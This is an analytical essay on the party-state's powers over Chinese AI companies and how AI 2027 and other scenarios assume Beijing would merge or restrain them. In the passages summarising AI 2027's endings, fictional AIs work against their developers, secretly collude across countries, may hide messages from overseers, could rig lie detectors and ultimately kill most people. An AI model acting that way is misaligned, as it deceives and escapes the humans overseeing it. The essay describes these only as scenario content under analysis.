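# Chinese party-state control over domestic AI developers: what AI scenarios assume and what Beijing does

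## What powers does the Chinese party-state hold over a private AI company?

Private companies build most of China's best-known AI models. They include Alibaba, Tencent, TikTok's owner ByteDance, and DeepSeek, a start-up with roots in a hedge fund, whose R1 model reached the world frontier in early 2025. The Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs, together called the party-state, license these companies, inspect them, invest in them and sometimes punish them. People who forecast the arrival of very powerful AI care how much further that control could go. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, Beijing brings its leading AI companies into one state-directed effort and sends most new AI chips to a single secure site.

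"Control" in such stories covers four abilities that are worth keeping apart:

- To know: officials learn what a developer is training, on which chips, and what the resulting model can do.
- To stop: they prevent or end something, such as a product launch, a share listing, a sale abroad or a training run.
- To steer: they change what a company works on, or where its money and chips go, while its own managers keep running it.
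- To merge: they put the staff, chips and trained models of several companies under one management.

Having one of these powers does not give the party-state the others. A company that wants to open a chatbot to the Chinese public must first pass a security assessment and file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which can block the launch. But China's 2023 rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures, do not cover research that a company keeps from the public, according to a guide by the law firm White & Case. The CAC can therefore block the chatbot while holding no filing on a model ten times as large that the same company is training for its own use. Similarly, a state-appointed director may hear every plan at board meetings and lose every vote, and a regulator that shuts a laboratory does not thereby transfer its researchers elsewhere.

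### Party and government

Party committees sit alongside government offices at every level and outrank them. A province's Party secretary, for example, is more powerful than its governor. At the centre, the State Council, China's cabinet, heads the ministries, while Party commissions above them, some of which Xi Jinping chairs, set direction. The CAC is both a state regulator and the working office of the Party's commission on cyberspace.

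The CAC began as a manager of online content. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe how it expanded into cybersecurity, data and algorithms during the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020. It now leads the regulation of generative AI, with powers to assess, inspect and penalise. Its main rival in AI policy has been the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning body, which gained influence after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, as China's leaders grew more worried about growth. Singer and Sheehan infer this partly from the order in which seven bodies signed the Interim Measures, where the NDRC came second, after the CAC. In China's system, that order is one measure of a ministry's influence, and it affects budgets and careers. The NDRC also houses the office that reviews foreign investment for national security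 risks.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issues the telecoms licences that online services need and makes industrial policy for chips and software. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export licensing, and a separate market regulator enforces competition law. The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and also signed the Interim Measures.

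Provincial and city governments compete to host AI companies, and they hand out subsidies, build research parks and run venture funds. They also police the companies they host. Authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, now reportedly screen investors before they can meet the company's managers, according to Singer and Sheehan.

### The instruments

The party-state's routine tools are licences and filings. Companies have had to file recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion since 2022, and public-facing generative models since August 2023. These requirements give the state strong power over a product when it launches but little power before then.

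Investigations do companies more damage. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* divides the regulation of technology firms into security, privacy and competition, each with a main statute and subordinate regulations. Under the privacy law, officials can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual revenue and order it to cease business. During the crackdown, regulators suspended the share listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days before trading was due to begin, and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. The statutes are so broad that officials have considerable choice over whom to investigate and when. An investigation lets them halt a company's activities or penalize it, and they also learn about the company in the process.

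China's Company Law requires firms to provide the "necessary conditions" for Party activity, as the US-China Business Council's *Fact Sheet* explains, and the Party's constitution requires a Party organisation in any company with three or more members. In state-owned enterprises, the Party group is expected to discuss and decide major issues. In private companies, according to Laband in the *China Business Review*, the Party organisation's expected role is mostly to check that the company follows the law and to oversee bodies such as trade unions. CSIS's *The New Challenge of Communist Corporate Governance* argues that the Party has more influence than outsiders assume, partly because Xi has told members that their first duty is to work for the Party. In 2018 survey data that MacroPolo analysed, 58.7% of private firms in the northwest had a Party organisation, compared with 31.5% in the south.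 Most firms without one said they employed too few Party members, which is unlikely to be true of a large AI company.

Golden shares are small state holdings, usually about 1%, that carry special rights. *China's Use of Golden Shares*, by the company-data firm Sayari, traces the system to a 2017 CAC order to online news services, though state groups had already used such stakes in media companies for about two years. The best view of how one works comes from ByteDance documents that Financial Times reporters saw and described in a 2023 article, republished by the NZ Herald. In April 2021 three state groups, one of them a fund with ties to the CAC, paid 2 million yuan for 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese unit and the right to nominate one of its three directors. They chose Wu Shugang, a Party official who had supervised online commentary at the CAC. Wu has a say over business strategy, investment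 plans, mergers and the pay of the top three executives, though the other two directors can outvote him on some of these matters. The unit cannot appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, in effect its chief censor, without his approval.

The one golden share whose terms are public gives its holder a veto over what users see and a minority voice in everything else. The power is usually described as stronger than that. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, wrote in the Oman Observer's *China's golden tech grab* (2022) that a state director would normally be able to veto important corporate decisions. Even so, she saw narrow limits. A state director has a say only in matters that reach the board, which excludes most daily operations, and a stake held by one agency does not restrain the others. It may not even restrain the agency that holds it. A CAC-backed entity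 had a board seat at Weibo, a social media platform, from 2020, and the CAC fined Weibo 44 times between January and November 2021. A research director choosing what to train next would rarely need the state director's consent.

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 is the broadest text on access to information. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) goes through it article by article. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support state intelligence work "according to law", and Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to demand that support. Article 16 lets them question people and examine their files, and Article 17 lets them commandeer communications equipment, buildings and other facilities. The law does not define "intelligence" or give the person questioned a right to refuse. Officials may detain people who "obstruct" the work, and the text does not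 distinguish obstruction from simply failing to help.

The law's drafters removed "enterprises" from the list of those who must assist, although Tanner doubts that this gives firms much relief, since officials can approach the staff as citizens. The law may also have changed less than the reaction to it suggests. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes it as codifying existing practice while adding significant new principles. On paper, the security services could enter an AI laboratory and ask what it is training, but these articles do not empower them to set a company's research agenda.

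The party-state can restrict both technology and people from leaving China. Under the Export Control Law of 2020 and an older catalogue of restricted technologies, a Chinese company needs a licence before it sends listed items abroad. Beijing added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue in August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The exit and entry law lets government departments bar citizens from leaving on national security grounds, but many travel restrictions are imposed less publicly. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that some DeepSeek employees have handed in their passports because they know things that might count as state secrets, and that leading AI researchers have received directives to avoid the United States.

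There is no sharp line between those directives and informal guidance, which officials give in a meeting or a phone call with no published rule behind it. Its force comes from what may happen to a company that ignores it. In 2021 the CAC advised Didi, a ride-hailing company, to complete a cybersecurity review before it listed its shares in New York. Didi went ahead anyway and raised $4.4 billion. Within days the CAC announced an investigation, and the pressure continued until Didi left the exchange. The CAC did not stop the listing in time, but the consequences for Didi were severe, and managers at other companies saw them.

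The state steers AI companies mainly through funding. It has launched dedicated national AI funds and committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. This money matters more as foreign investors withdraw. They took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture capital by deal value in 2018 and roughly 20% in 2023. An investor's leverage depends on how badly the company needs the cash. When DeepSeek first took outside money in June 2026, the national AI fund put in about 1 billion of some 51 billion yuan and was reportedly the only outside investor to receive votes, according to CIW's newsletter article *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026). The founder kept about 84% of the control. The state also steers developers, more gently, through procurement. State-owned enterprises and local governments rushed to adopt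 DeepSeek's models in 2025, which rewards a developer for building what officials want to use.

None of these instruments lets Beijing order private companies to merge. The state can reorganise the enterprises it owns, and regulators can approve or block mergers that private firms propose. To force a merger between private firms, Beijing would have to combine several tools, such as an investigation and an offer of state capital, or pass a new law.

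### Could a company refuse?

Many observers think the missing legal power hardly matters, because no private Chinese firm can hold out against the Party. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, in *Party-state capitalism in China*, argue that the Party now puts its political survival ahead of economic development, that the party-state increasingly uses its power to discipline private capital, and that entrepreneurs have to follow the Party line. Tanner's reading of the intelligence law supports the observers' view, because a company that wants to resist a demand has no clear procedure for delaying it or suing. So does the crackdown, in which Beijing was willing to wreck the for-profit tutoring industry, worth tens of billions of dollars, and no technology company won a public fight with the government.

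Other scholars focus on bargaining within the bureaucracy. Brødsgaard credits the term "fragmented authoritarianism" to a 1988 study by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, and in *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China*, Lieberthal and Lampton (1992) explain how it works. Many ministries and provinces cannot give each other orders because of their ranks. A large project therefore needs consent from several bodies, each of which has a near-veto and trades its consent for resources. The reforms of the 1980s also let localities raise money outside the central budget, which made it easier for them to disregard Beijing. In this account, leaders still have substantial power, but they depend on agencies with their own interests to inform them and carry out their decisions.

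Some bargaining of this kind has happened in AI policy. Chinese scholars objected to the CAC's first draft of the generative AI rules, published in April 2023, and Baidu, a search company with its own chatbot, quietly lobbied over it. The final text that July was softer. Companies have also bargained over golden shares. According to a person close to Tencent cited in the Financial Times report, the company wanted a government entity from its home city of Shenzhen to take the stake instead of the Beijing fund that had bought into its competitors.

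Lieberthal acknowledged that the evidence for the model came overwhelmingly from interviews in the economic agencies. No scholar had gained real access to the civilian security organs or systematic access to anyone at the rank of minister or above. He also placed the fragmentation below the very top of the system. A takeover of AI companies would probably run through the top leadership and the security services, where the model has the least support.

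Xi has also centralised a good deal since then, and scholars disagree about how much of the model survives. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Beyond Fragmentation* prefers the term "flexible authoritarianism", in which the centre sets goals and lets its agents act within unwritten limits. Lim (2021), in *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?*, tested the older model on military-civil fusion, Xi's programme to join defence and civilian industry. The programme is a good test for AI because Xi personally backed it and in January 2017 set up a central commission for it, which he chaired. Four years later, Lim could not conclude that the fragmentation had ended. The military, the planning commission and the agency that owns the state companies appeared to want different things, a dozen defence conglomerates had their own interests to protect, and local versions of the programme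 were multiplying without a common guideline. Lim allows that Beijing may have held back on purpose, to preserve initiative at lower levels.

When Beijing gives an order to one company, the evidence favours the sceptics of private independence. Didi misjudged the CAC once but could not outlast it. A merger would also require agencies and provinces to give up companies, chips and budgets to one another, and Xi's own commission had not visibly secured that kind of cooperation after four years.

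## How does Beijing take over Chinese AI research in AI 2027?

In *AI 2027* Beijing draws rival AI companies into one project in about a year.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in dated chapters that run to October 2027, followed by two alternative endings. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-author Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They call the scenario a best guess, and they chose 2027 because it was the single most likely year for superhuman AI in their forecasts, though their median dates were somewhat later. The leading American developer in the scenario is a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent, is also fictional, which avoids having to choose among DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba.

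### The General Secretary's decision

By mid-2026 in AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's compute, the processing power of chips good enough to train and run large AI models. The scenario measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. China has 3 million, twice as many as a year before. Of the 1.5 million it gained, 800,000 come from chips made by Huawei, 450,000 from smuggled Nvidia hardware and 250,000 from weaker foreign chips that China can import legally.

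DeepCent does impressive work with its share of compute but runs about six months behind OpenBrain. AI 2027 compares this to January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 about a month after OpenAI released o1, a model of similar ability. It argues that the real gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably had a model as good as R1 in-house for some time.

AI 2027 attributes China's weak position in AI to American export controls and a lack of support from Beijing. The scenario's unnamed General Secretary prefers factories to software and distrusts software companies, although his government has been trying hard to build up chipmaking. Then hawks in the Party warn him that China can no longer ignore the race to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He commits fully to the AI push he had tried to avoid and begins to nationalise AI research.

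The companies start sharing information at once, but at first they exchange only ideas because they are busy finishing earlier work. By the end of 2026 they also exchange model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and split tasks between their datacentres. One campus might train a new model while another produces synthetic data for it and a third runs experiments. Over a year, the best researchers merge into a collective that DeepCent leads.

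Meanwhile Beijing creates a Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at Tianwan, the world's largest nuclear power plant. It will hold a huge datacentre for DeepCent, along with secure offices and housing to which the researchers will eventually move. The site has enough power for what would be the world's largest centralised cluster, but China is at least a year from having enough chips to use it. In mid-2026 the collective uses almost 50% of the country's compute. Over 80% of new chips go to the CDZ, and that share passes 90% by the end of the year.

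In AI 2027, one decision lets officials find out what every leading company is doing, direct how its chips are used and merge its staff with those of its rivals. In reality, DeepSeek's founder still controlled his company in mid-2026.

### The stolen model

Pooling resources does not close China's gap in algorithms, because OpenBrain's better models speed up its own research. Chinese intelligence therefore plans to steal one of those models. Party leaders expect only one chance, because OpenBrain would tighten its security after a theft. They must choose between taking Agent-1 now and waiting for a stronger model. They wait for Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and steal it in February 2027.

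In AI 2027, the thieves use an insider's credentials to access about 25 servers and copy some 4% of the model, a file of roughly three terabytes, from each, slowly enough to avoid a conspicuous spike in traffic. They take the whole model in under two hours. An AI system monitoring OpenBrain's network detects the theft, and the President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent.

The attacks do little immediate damage because 40% of China's compute now sits in the CDZ, where engineers have cut outside connections and divided the project into closed compartments. The site holds 2 million H100-equivalents and draws 2 gigawatts. DeepCent still has only half of OpenBrain's compute, on a mixture of lower-quality chips that are hard to link together. Agent-2 helps with this, and within a month or so DeepCent uses its hardware almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs.

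In *AI 2027*, centralisation is China's only advantage by August 2027. The country has 10% of the world's compute, compared with 20% for OpenBrain alone and 70% for all American companies combined. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and progressing half as fast. Hawks in Beijing want to act against Taiwan, whose factories make most American AI chips, while doves want another attempt at theft. Beijing also approaches Washington about an arms control treaty, without success.

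### China in the two endings

The endings split in October 2027, after OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. A month later DeepCent is three months behind, and the General Secretary badly wants both sides to slow down. He fears that advanced AI would let the United States overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with evidence that the systems may not share their makers' goals. He offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause, which assumes he could make DeepCent stop. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and the race continues.

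Early in 2028, China's AI, DeepCent-2, and its American counterpart secretly agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Each persuades its government to speed up weapons production. In 2029, under a peace deal the AIs proposed, both countries replace their systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It inherits the distorted aims of both, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

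In the slowdown ending, the committee votes the other way, and OpenBrain gives up its lead to rebuild its AI on a design that people can monitor more easily. Here AI 2027 expresses less confidence that concentration helps China. American cyberattacks, and the fear of them, slow DeepCent by about 25%, partly because it has to test its datasets repeatedly for sabotage. The CDZ gave DeepCent better security early on, but it also created a single point of failure. Attackers who cannot get in over the network can target chips in transit, the site's small staff or its electricity.

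DeepCent does not slow down to rebuild its AI. It hopes its existing safety tests will catch a disloyal model, but they do not. DeepCent-2 may be hiding messages to the American AI in its public writing, and Washington has no good way to convince Beijing of this, because Beijing would not trust an American lie detector and China's own AIs might rig a Chinese one. In both endings of AI 2027, the Party cannot control DeepCent's AI, despite its complete control of the company.

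### Do the chip figures add up?

If the 2 million H100-equivalents in the CDZ in February 2027 are 40% of China's total, China has 5 million, up from 3 million in mid-2026. The CDZ started from nothing, so 80% of the 2 million added since then would give it 1.6 million, and 90% would give it 1.8 million. To reach 2 million, it must have received every new AI chip in the country since the General Secretary's decision, or taken the missing 200,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents from companies that were already using them.

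The gap probably comes from a mistake about dates. AI 2027 notes that China's compute had doubled "since early 2026", which makes half of the 5 million new, and 80% of that half is 40% of the total. But Beijing began diverting chips only in mid-2026, and China would have gained about 500,000 H100-equivalents in the months before that. The calculation gives the CDZ 80% of those too, or 400,000, which is exactly the shortfall at the 80% rate.

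Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, the scenario's supplement on chips, provides a second way to check. Dean puts the world's stock at 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million a year later and 100 million at the end of 2027, and expects China to hold about 12% throughout. If the stock grows at a steady rate between those dates, the two sets of figures compare like this:

| Date | China's total in the scenario (millions) | 12% of Dean's world stock (millions) | In the CDZ (millions) |
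| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2025 | 1.5 | 1.5 | none |
| Mid-2026 | 3.0 | 3.2 | none yet |
| February 2027 | 5.0 (implied) | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| August 2027 | 8.3 (implied) | 8.8 | 5.0 |

The totals agree well. But on Dean's figures, a CDZ with 40% of national compute in February 2027 would still have taken well over 90% of the compute China had added since mid-2026. That fits the scenario only if the rate it gives for the end of the year applied from the first week.

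Other figures in AI 2027 are less consistent. The share of new chips going to the CDZ passes 90% by the end of 2026 in one note but is still 80% "in late 2026" in another. In the scenario, "almost all" of China's compute is working for DeepCent by August 2027, but in the accompanying note DeepCent has only 75%, with 60% in the CDZ and 15% elsewhere.

None of this would change the story much. If the CDZ had received only its 80%, it would hold 32% of national compute instead of 40%, and the American cyberattacks would presumably still fail. The electricity figure also looks reasonable. Two gigawatts for 2 million H100-equivalents is one kilowatt each. Dean expects a world average of 700 watts for 2026, but China's older chips would use more power for the same work.

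The scenario requires Beijing to requisition Huawei's output and also to collect smuggled chips from buyers who have strong reasons to hide them. In the year to mid-2026, Huawei supplied about 53% of China's new compute. If the mix of sources stays the same, Beijing could take every Huawei chip and still need more than half of all smuggled and imported chips to reach 80% of new compute. At 100%, no company could keep any new chips for itself.

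Some of the chips may be outside China. Dean estimates that China used about 14% of the world's compute in late 2024, of which its four largest technology companies owned roughly 9 percentage points. Most of the rest had foreign owners, and much of it was in Malaysia and Singapore, from where Chinese users rented it or smuggled it home. If the scenario's 12% counts compute in the same way, Beijing could not send all of it to Tianwan by decree. The real total may also be smaller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese ownership at just over 5% of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, although that count leaves out some chips.

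### The leader's will and the state's capacity

*AI 2027* gives reasons for most of what surrounds the takeover. It estimates China's chip count by adding up the sources of those chips, and it explains the theft in terms of insiders, servers and bandwidth. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) reports a poll of security professionals in which most expected a state to steal a leading American model before 2030.

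AI 2027 gives much less support for the takeover itself. Dean writes that the team "separately" predicts that China will start to unify its AI companies around mid-2026, then works out what this would do for security. The chapter in which the takeover happens names no law or ministry. It shows no objections from founders, and no dispute from Tencent and Alibaba, or their fictional equivalents, over why DeepCent should lead. Its few sentences of explanation are about why the General Secretary changes his mind.

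The takeover in *AI 2027* rests on two separate assumptions. The first is that China's leader will come to see AI as a race he has to win and will want the companies combined. The second is that, if he wants this, the Party and the ministries can do it within a year without wrecking the research. In the scenario, the obstacle is the leader's reluctance, and once he overcomes it the state can combine the companies. Evidence for the first assumption, such as a speech by Xi that puts AI at the top of the national agenda, doesn't support the second. Evidence for the second would be rival companies handing over their chips and working code when officials told them to.

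AI 2027 describes its forecast through 2026 as much better grounded than what comes later, because it could extend existing trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. The takeover falls within this period, but it is a forecast of one man's decision and of how several hundred thousand officials and employees respond, rather than an extension of those trends.

AI 2027 describes the American side quite differently. In February 2027 a staffer drafts options that run up to nationalising OpenBrain, but the President's advisers, who come from the technology industry, talk him out of it. Later the White House plans to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to give OpenBrain the datacentres of its weaker competitors. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that if the chief executives resisted, this would be "a huge political and legal nightmare", and suggest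 that the government might buy them off. In the slowdown ending, the merger works because the companies' leaders cooperate, accepting token payments and joining OpenBrain under a new governing structure. Even then, American companies hold 70% of world compute but can easily combine only 50 percentage points of it. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but retreats when employees protest.

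In AI 2027, nobody in China has to be bought off, and no employees protest. Some difference between the two countries is reasonable, since a private Chinese company has little hope of winning a fight with the Party. But the American half of the scenario includes what makes mergers hard, namely founders with their own ambitions and staff who might leave. A Chinese founder may have less power to refuse than an American one and still be just as necessary to the project.

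AI 2027 does include some obstacles on the Chinese side. The collective gets only half of national compute at first because the rest is used elsewhere, mainly to run social networks' recommendation systems, and because much of it sits in small, scattered clusters. Only 80% of new chips go to the CDZ at first, since companies have already secured large orders for other purposes and do not want to contribute all their compute to the national effort. This is the only place where AI 2027 allows that a Chinese company might hold something back. Mixed hardware also makes training slower and more prone to failure. Dean estimates that in late 2024, the starting point, only about a fifth of the compute China used went to developing advanced AI.

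In AI 2027, time or technology removes most of these obstacles. The reluctant companies have mostly given way by the end of 2026, and Agent-2 deals with the mixed hardware in about a month. The obstacles are also nearly all about chips, though people might be the harder part of a merger. Dean expects the leading Chinese project to grow roughly fivefold from about 200 employees in 2024, and then to cut the number with access to its main secrets to between 100 and 300 during 2027. Beijing would have to persuade the best researchers of several competing companies to move to a guarded site beside a nuclear plant, and then shut most of them out of the important work. AI 2027 does not discuss how this might go wrong.

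AI 2027 describes itself as one of many possible futures and asks readers to write alternatives. It also follows two countries for several years, so it has to cover a lot of institutional detail quickly. These are fair defences of the scenario, but they are not reasons to think the takeover would work.

### Why the rival has to be close

The most important decision in *AI 2027* is whether OpenBrain stops using Agent-4, and China's position is a large part of the argument for continuing. OpenBrain's safety team has suspicious but inconclusive evidence against the model. The company's leaders respond that DeepCent is just two months behind, so a pause could hand China the lead "and with it, control over the future". The less worried researchers repeat the two-month figure to the committee and add that the United States could risk slowing down only if it sabotaged the Chinese project, probably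 with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty.

The gap first becomes so small because China steals Agent-2. Its spies could have done that even if DeepCent, Tencent and Alibaba had remained competitors, and Beijing could then have given the weights to any one of them. The takeover matters more after the theft. A stolen model helps only a developer with enough chips to run it and keep training it, and in AI 2027 compute is the main limit on research on both sides by the summer of 2027. DeepCent works at half OpenBrain's pace even with three-quarters or more of China's chips, and with a quarter of them it would presumably fall behind much faster. An ordinary company's datacentres would also have been far more exposed to the American cyberattacks than the CDZ was.

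In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a committee of company executives and defence officials decides that a pause is too dangerous because China is two months behind. A month later the gap is three months and China is asking for a treaty, but OpenBrain's leaders refuse because they are ahead. *AI 2027* also gives the committee members another motive, which is that they would lose a great deal of power if research slowed. If DeepCent had been further behind, they would have lost their best argument against a pause, but they might have voted the same way.

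## What do other scenarios assume about Beijing's control?

AI 2027 assumes Beijing gains all four abilities within about a year. Other writers on the race, and some who doubt it will happen, assume less control by the Chinese state. How much control they assume depends on whether they expect a race, a treaty or a slow spread of AI through the economy.

### Races without a merger

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, ten months before AI 2027. He expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, by about the end of the decade. He warned that once China's leaders understood this, they would try to build power plants and chip factories faster than the United States could, and to steal algorithms from American laboratories, which he considered badly guarded. This construction would require Beijing to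 steer money and building work on an enormous scale, and he cited China's industrial record as evidence that it could. That record is strong, but building power stations quickly is a very different task from getting rival software companies to pool their researchers.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) criticises him for seeming to assume that China would not start a preventive war while the United States pulled ahead. On this reading, Washington would then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its preferred safety rules or disarm and overthrow the regime at a tolerable cost. In the peaceful case, Beijing would have to impose those rules on its own laboratories, much as it would under a treaty.

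Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories as under the "jurisdiction and control" of the Communist Party. Anthropic is an American developer that competes with the Chinese companies it describes. The paper presents two scenarios. In the one Anthropic wants, Washington tightens its controls on chips and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, Washington takes no further action, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up some of the difference by putting AI to use faster.

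Beijing pushes businesses and government bodies to adopt AI, and its army and hackers use what the companies build, but it does not merge any companies in either scenario. The companies catch up by smuggling chips, renting data centres abroad and "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on those models' outputs. Control here mostly means that the state has access to the companies' models. Anthropic's example is Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding software vulnerabilities, which it released only to selected partners in April 2026. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Party would have had first access to it. It also expects a government that controls a new model to put it to military use within weeks.

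Anthropic's evidence for this is weaker than its wording suggests. It points out that the Chinese army buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. But purchases of products already on sale don't show that the army has any claim on unreleased ones. The 2017 intelligence law, which lets the security services demand help and question staff, would be better evidence.

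Some of Anthropic's other evidence is about companies acting on their own. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest American models, but doesn't show that officials told them to. It cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia, where Beijing can't simply send officials to collect the hardware. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. If the Party controls these companies as fully as Anthropic implies, it has not used that control to make them publish such results.

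If the Party could not get a company's best model early, the military and hacking advantages in Anthropic's darker scenario would arrive later. The argument for restricting chips would mostly still hold, because fewer chips slow a laboratory whoever controls it. Early access matters less when a company publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because defenders elsewhere get it too. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models proprietary, which strengthens its case. But Anthropic would gain commercially from most of the policies it recommends, so its description of Chinese companies needs support from sources without that interest.

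### A treaty that every Chinese laboratory has to obey

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, recommends a way to avoid the disaster described in its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. It is not a prediction. In its timeline, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but "decisive action" by the American and Chinese governments delays it to 2040. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

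Beijing does not nationalise anything in Plan A. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that existing companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, keep training and selling models. Both governments limit how capable the models may be and raise that limit at the same rate. Several rival companies in several countries eventually reach the top permitted level. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, counts this as a benefit because he fears what a monopoly would do with the technology.

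The two governments enforce the limit by controlling AI chips. They tell the few companies that design and manufacture the chips to supply only licensed customers. Then they track down the chips already in use and move them into licensed data centres, where each country admits the other's auditors. Alexander reports an estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and that the chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either government halt them.

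So Beijing has to know where nearly every chip is, steer new ones to approved sites and stop any company that breaks the limit. Alexander calls controlling the supply of new chips easy and finding the old ones "only slightly harder". Most old chips sit in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and the rest should be traceable through the customer records of Nvidia and other suppliers.

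China may be the hardest place to find AI chips. In AI 2027, smuggled Nvidia hardware makes up 30% of the compute China gains in the year to mid-2026. The supplier's records don't show where those chips went after smugglers got them, so Beijing would need its police and provincial officials to find them, in provinces that have spent years courting the companies that hold them. Huge data centres would be easier to find, because they are visible however their owners obtained the chips. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo puts about 99% of AI-relevant compute in large sites that governments could declare. But in AI 2027, much of China's compute in 2026 is in small, scattered clusters. Both could be true if Chinese companies consolidate their compute before 2029, or if the 99% is an overall figure and China's share is lower.

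The halt switch reduces how much the plan depends on Beijing. Once a company's chips are in an inspected site, Washington could stop them even if Chinese regulators could not or would not. But a country that halts another's chips invites retaliation against its own, so the switch is poorly suited to disciplining one company for a minor violation. Ordinary enforcement stays with Beijing. As Kokotajlo describes it, each country regulates its own companies and everyone else can check.

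Kokotajlo also wants companies to publish essentially everything about how they train their models. Beijing has recently done the opposite, reportedly limiting travel by DeepSeek staff to protect the company's secrets. Plan A would need Beijing to order DeepSeek to show its methods to American rivals.

The plan contains one scene in which Beijing has to overrule a Chinese company. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique published on LessWrong, quotes it at length. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills after its release. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban because safety testing depends on examining a model before release. The President calls Xi Jinping, they threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. Regulators then settle the details.

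The company that made the discovery plays no further part in the scenario. Because the research is public, every laboratory in China can read it, and Xi's promise is worth something only if all of them give up the method. Publication lets Washington notice the breakthrough, but it also increases the number of companies Beijing has to restrain.

Critics have focused on whether Beijing would want the deal. Alexander argues that China shares American fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at about eight months and doubts that a rising power that dominates batteries, drones and electricity production would accept such invasive inspections to avoid being overtaken. It also objects that the plan gives the two governments no way to settle disputes other than wrecking each other's compute. A member of the Plan A team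 replied that the country falling behind usually wants a deal more, but conceded that the argument weakens if China catches up.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, sees Washington as the obstacle to the plan. The plan attracts China by giving its companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, and he thinks Americans are likely to find those concessions unacceptable. But a deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The reactions gathered in *introduction for and reactions to plan a* include the similar view that China would accept equality in AI but would not sign a deal that ruled it out.

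These arguments are about what Beijing would be willing to do. If it signed but could not control its companies, the failure would look much like cheating to American officials, who would have to guess which it was. The planners have mostly modelled deliberate cheating, in which a government hides some chips and trains a dangerous model in secret. A commenter who appears to belong to the team, writing under *introduction for and reactions to plan a*, estimates that a hidden project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal. The commenter gives the project roughly a 10% chance of reaching top-expert level undetected before 2040, and gives the deal about a 50% chance of collapsing or badly degrading by then.

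The authors estimate a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A happens. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. Anthropic's account of distillation supports this argument, although Anthropic uses it to argue for widening the American lead. If he is right, part of the restraint on Chinese laboratories would not depend on Beijing's authority.

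### Slow progress and strong defences

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, sorts five scenarios by whether AI research automates itself quickly or progress is gradual, and by whether one dominant actor leads development or many compete. Development can count as "centralised" without a state takeover. In the Big AI scenario, a few large companies dominate, and China lags because it lacks hardware.

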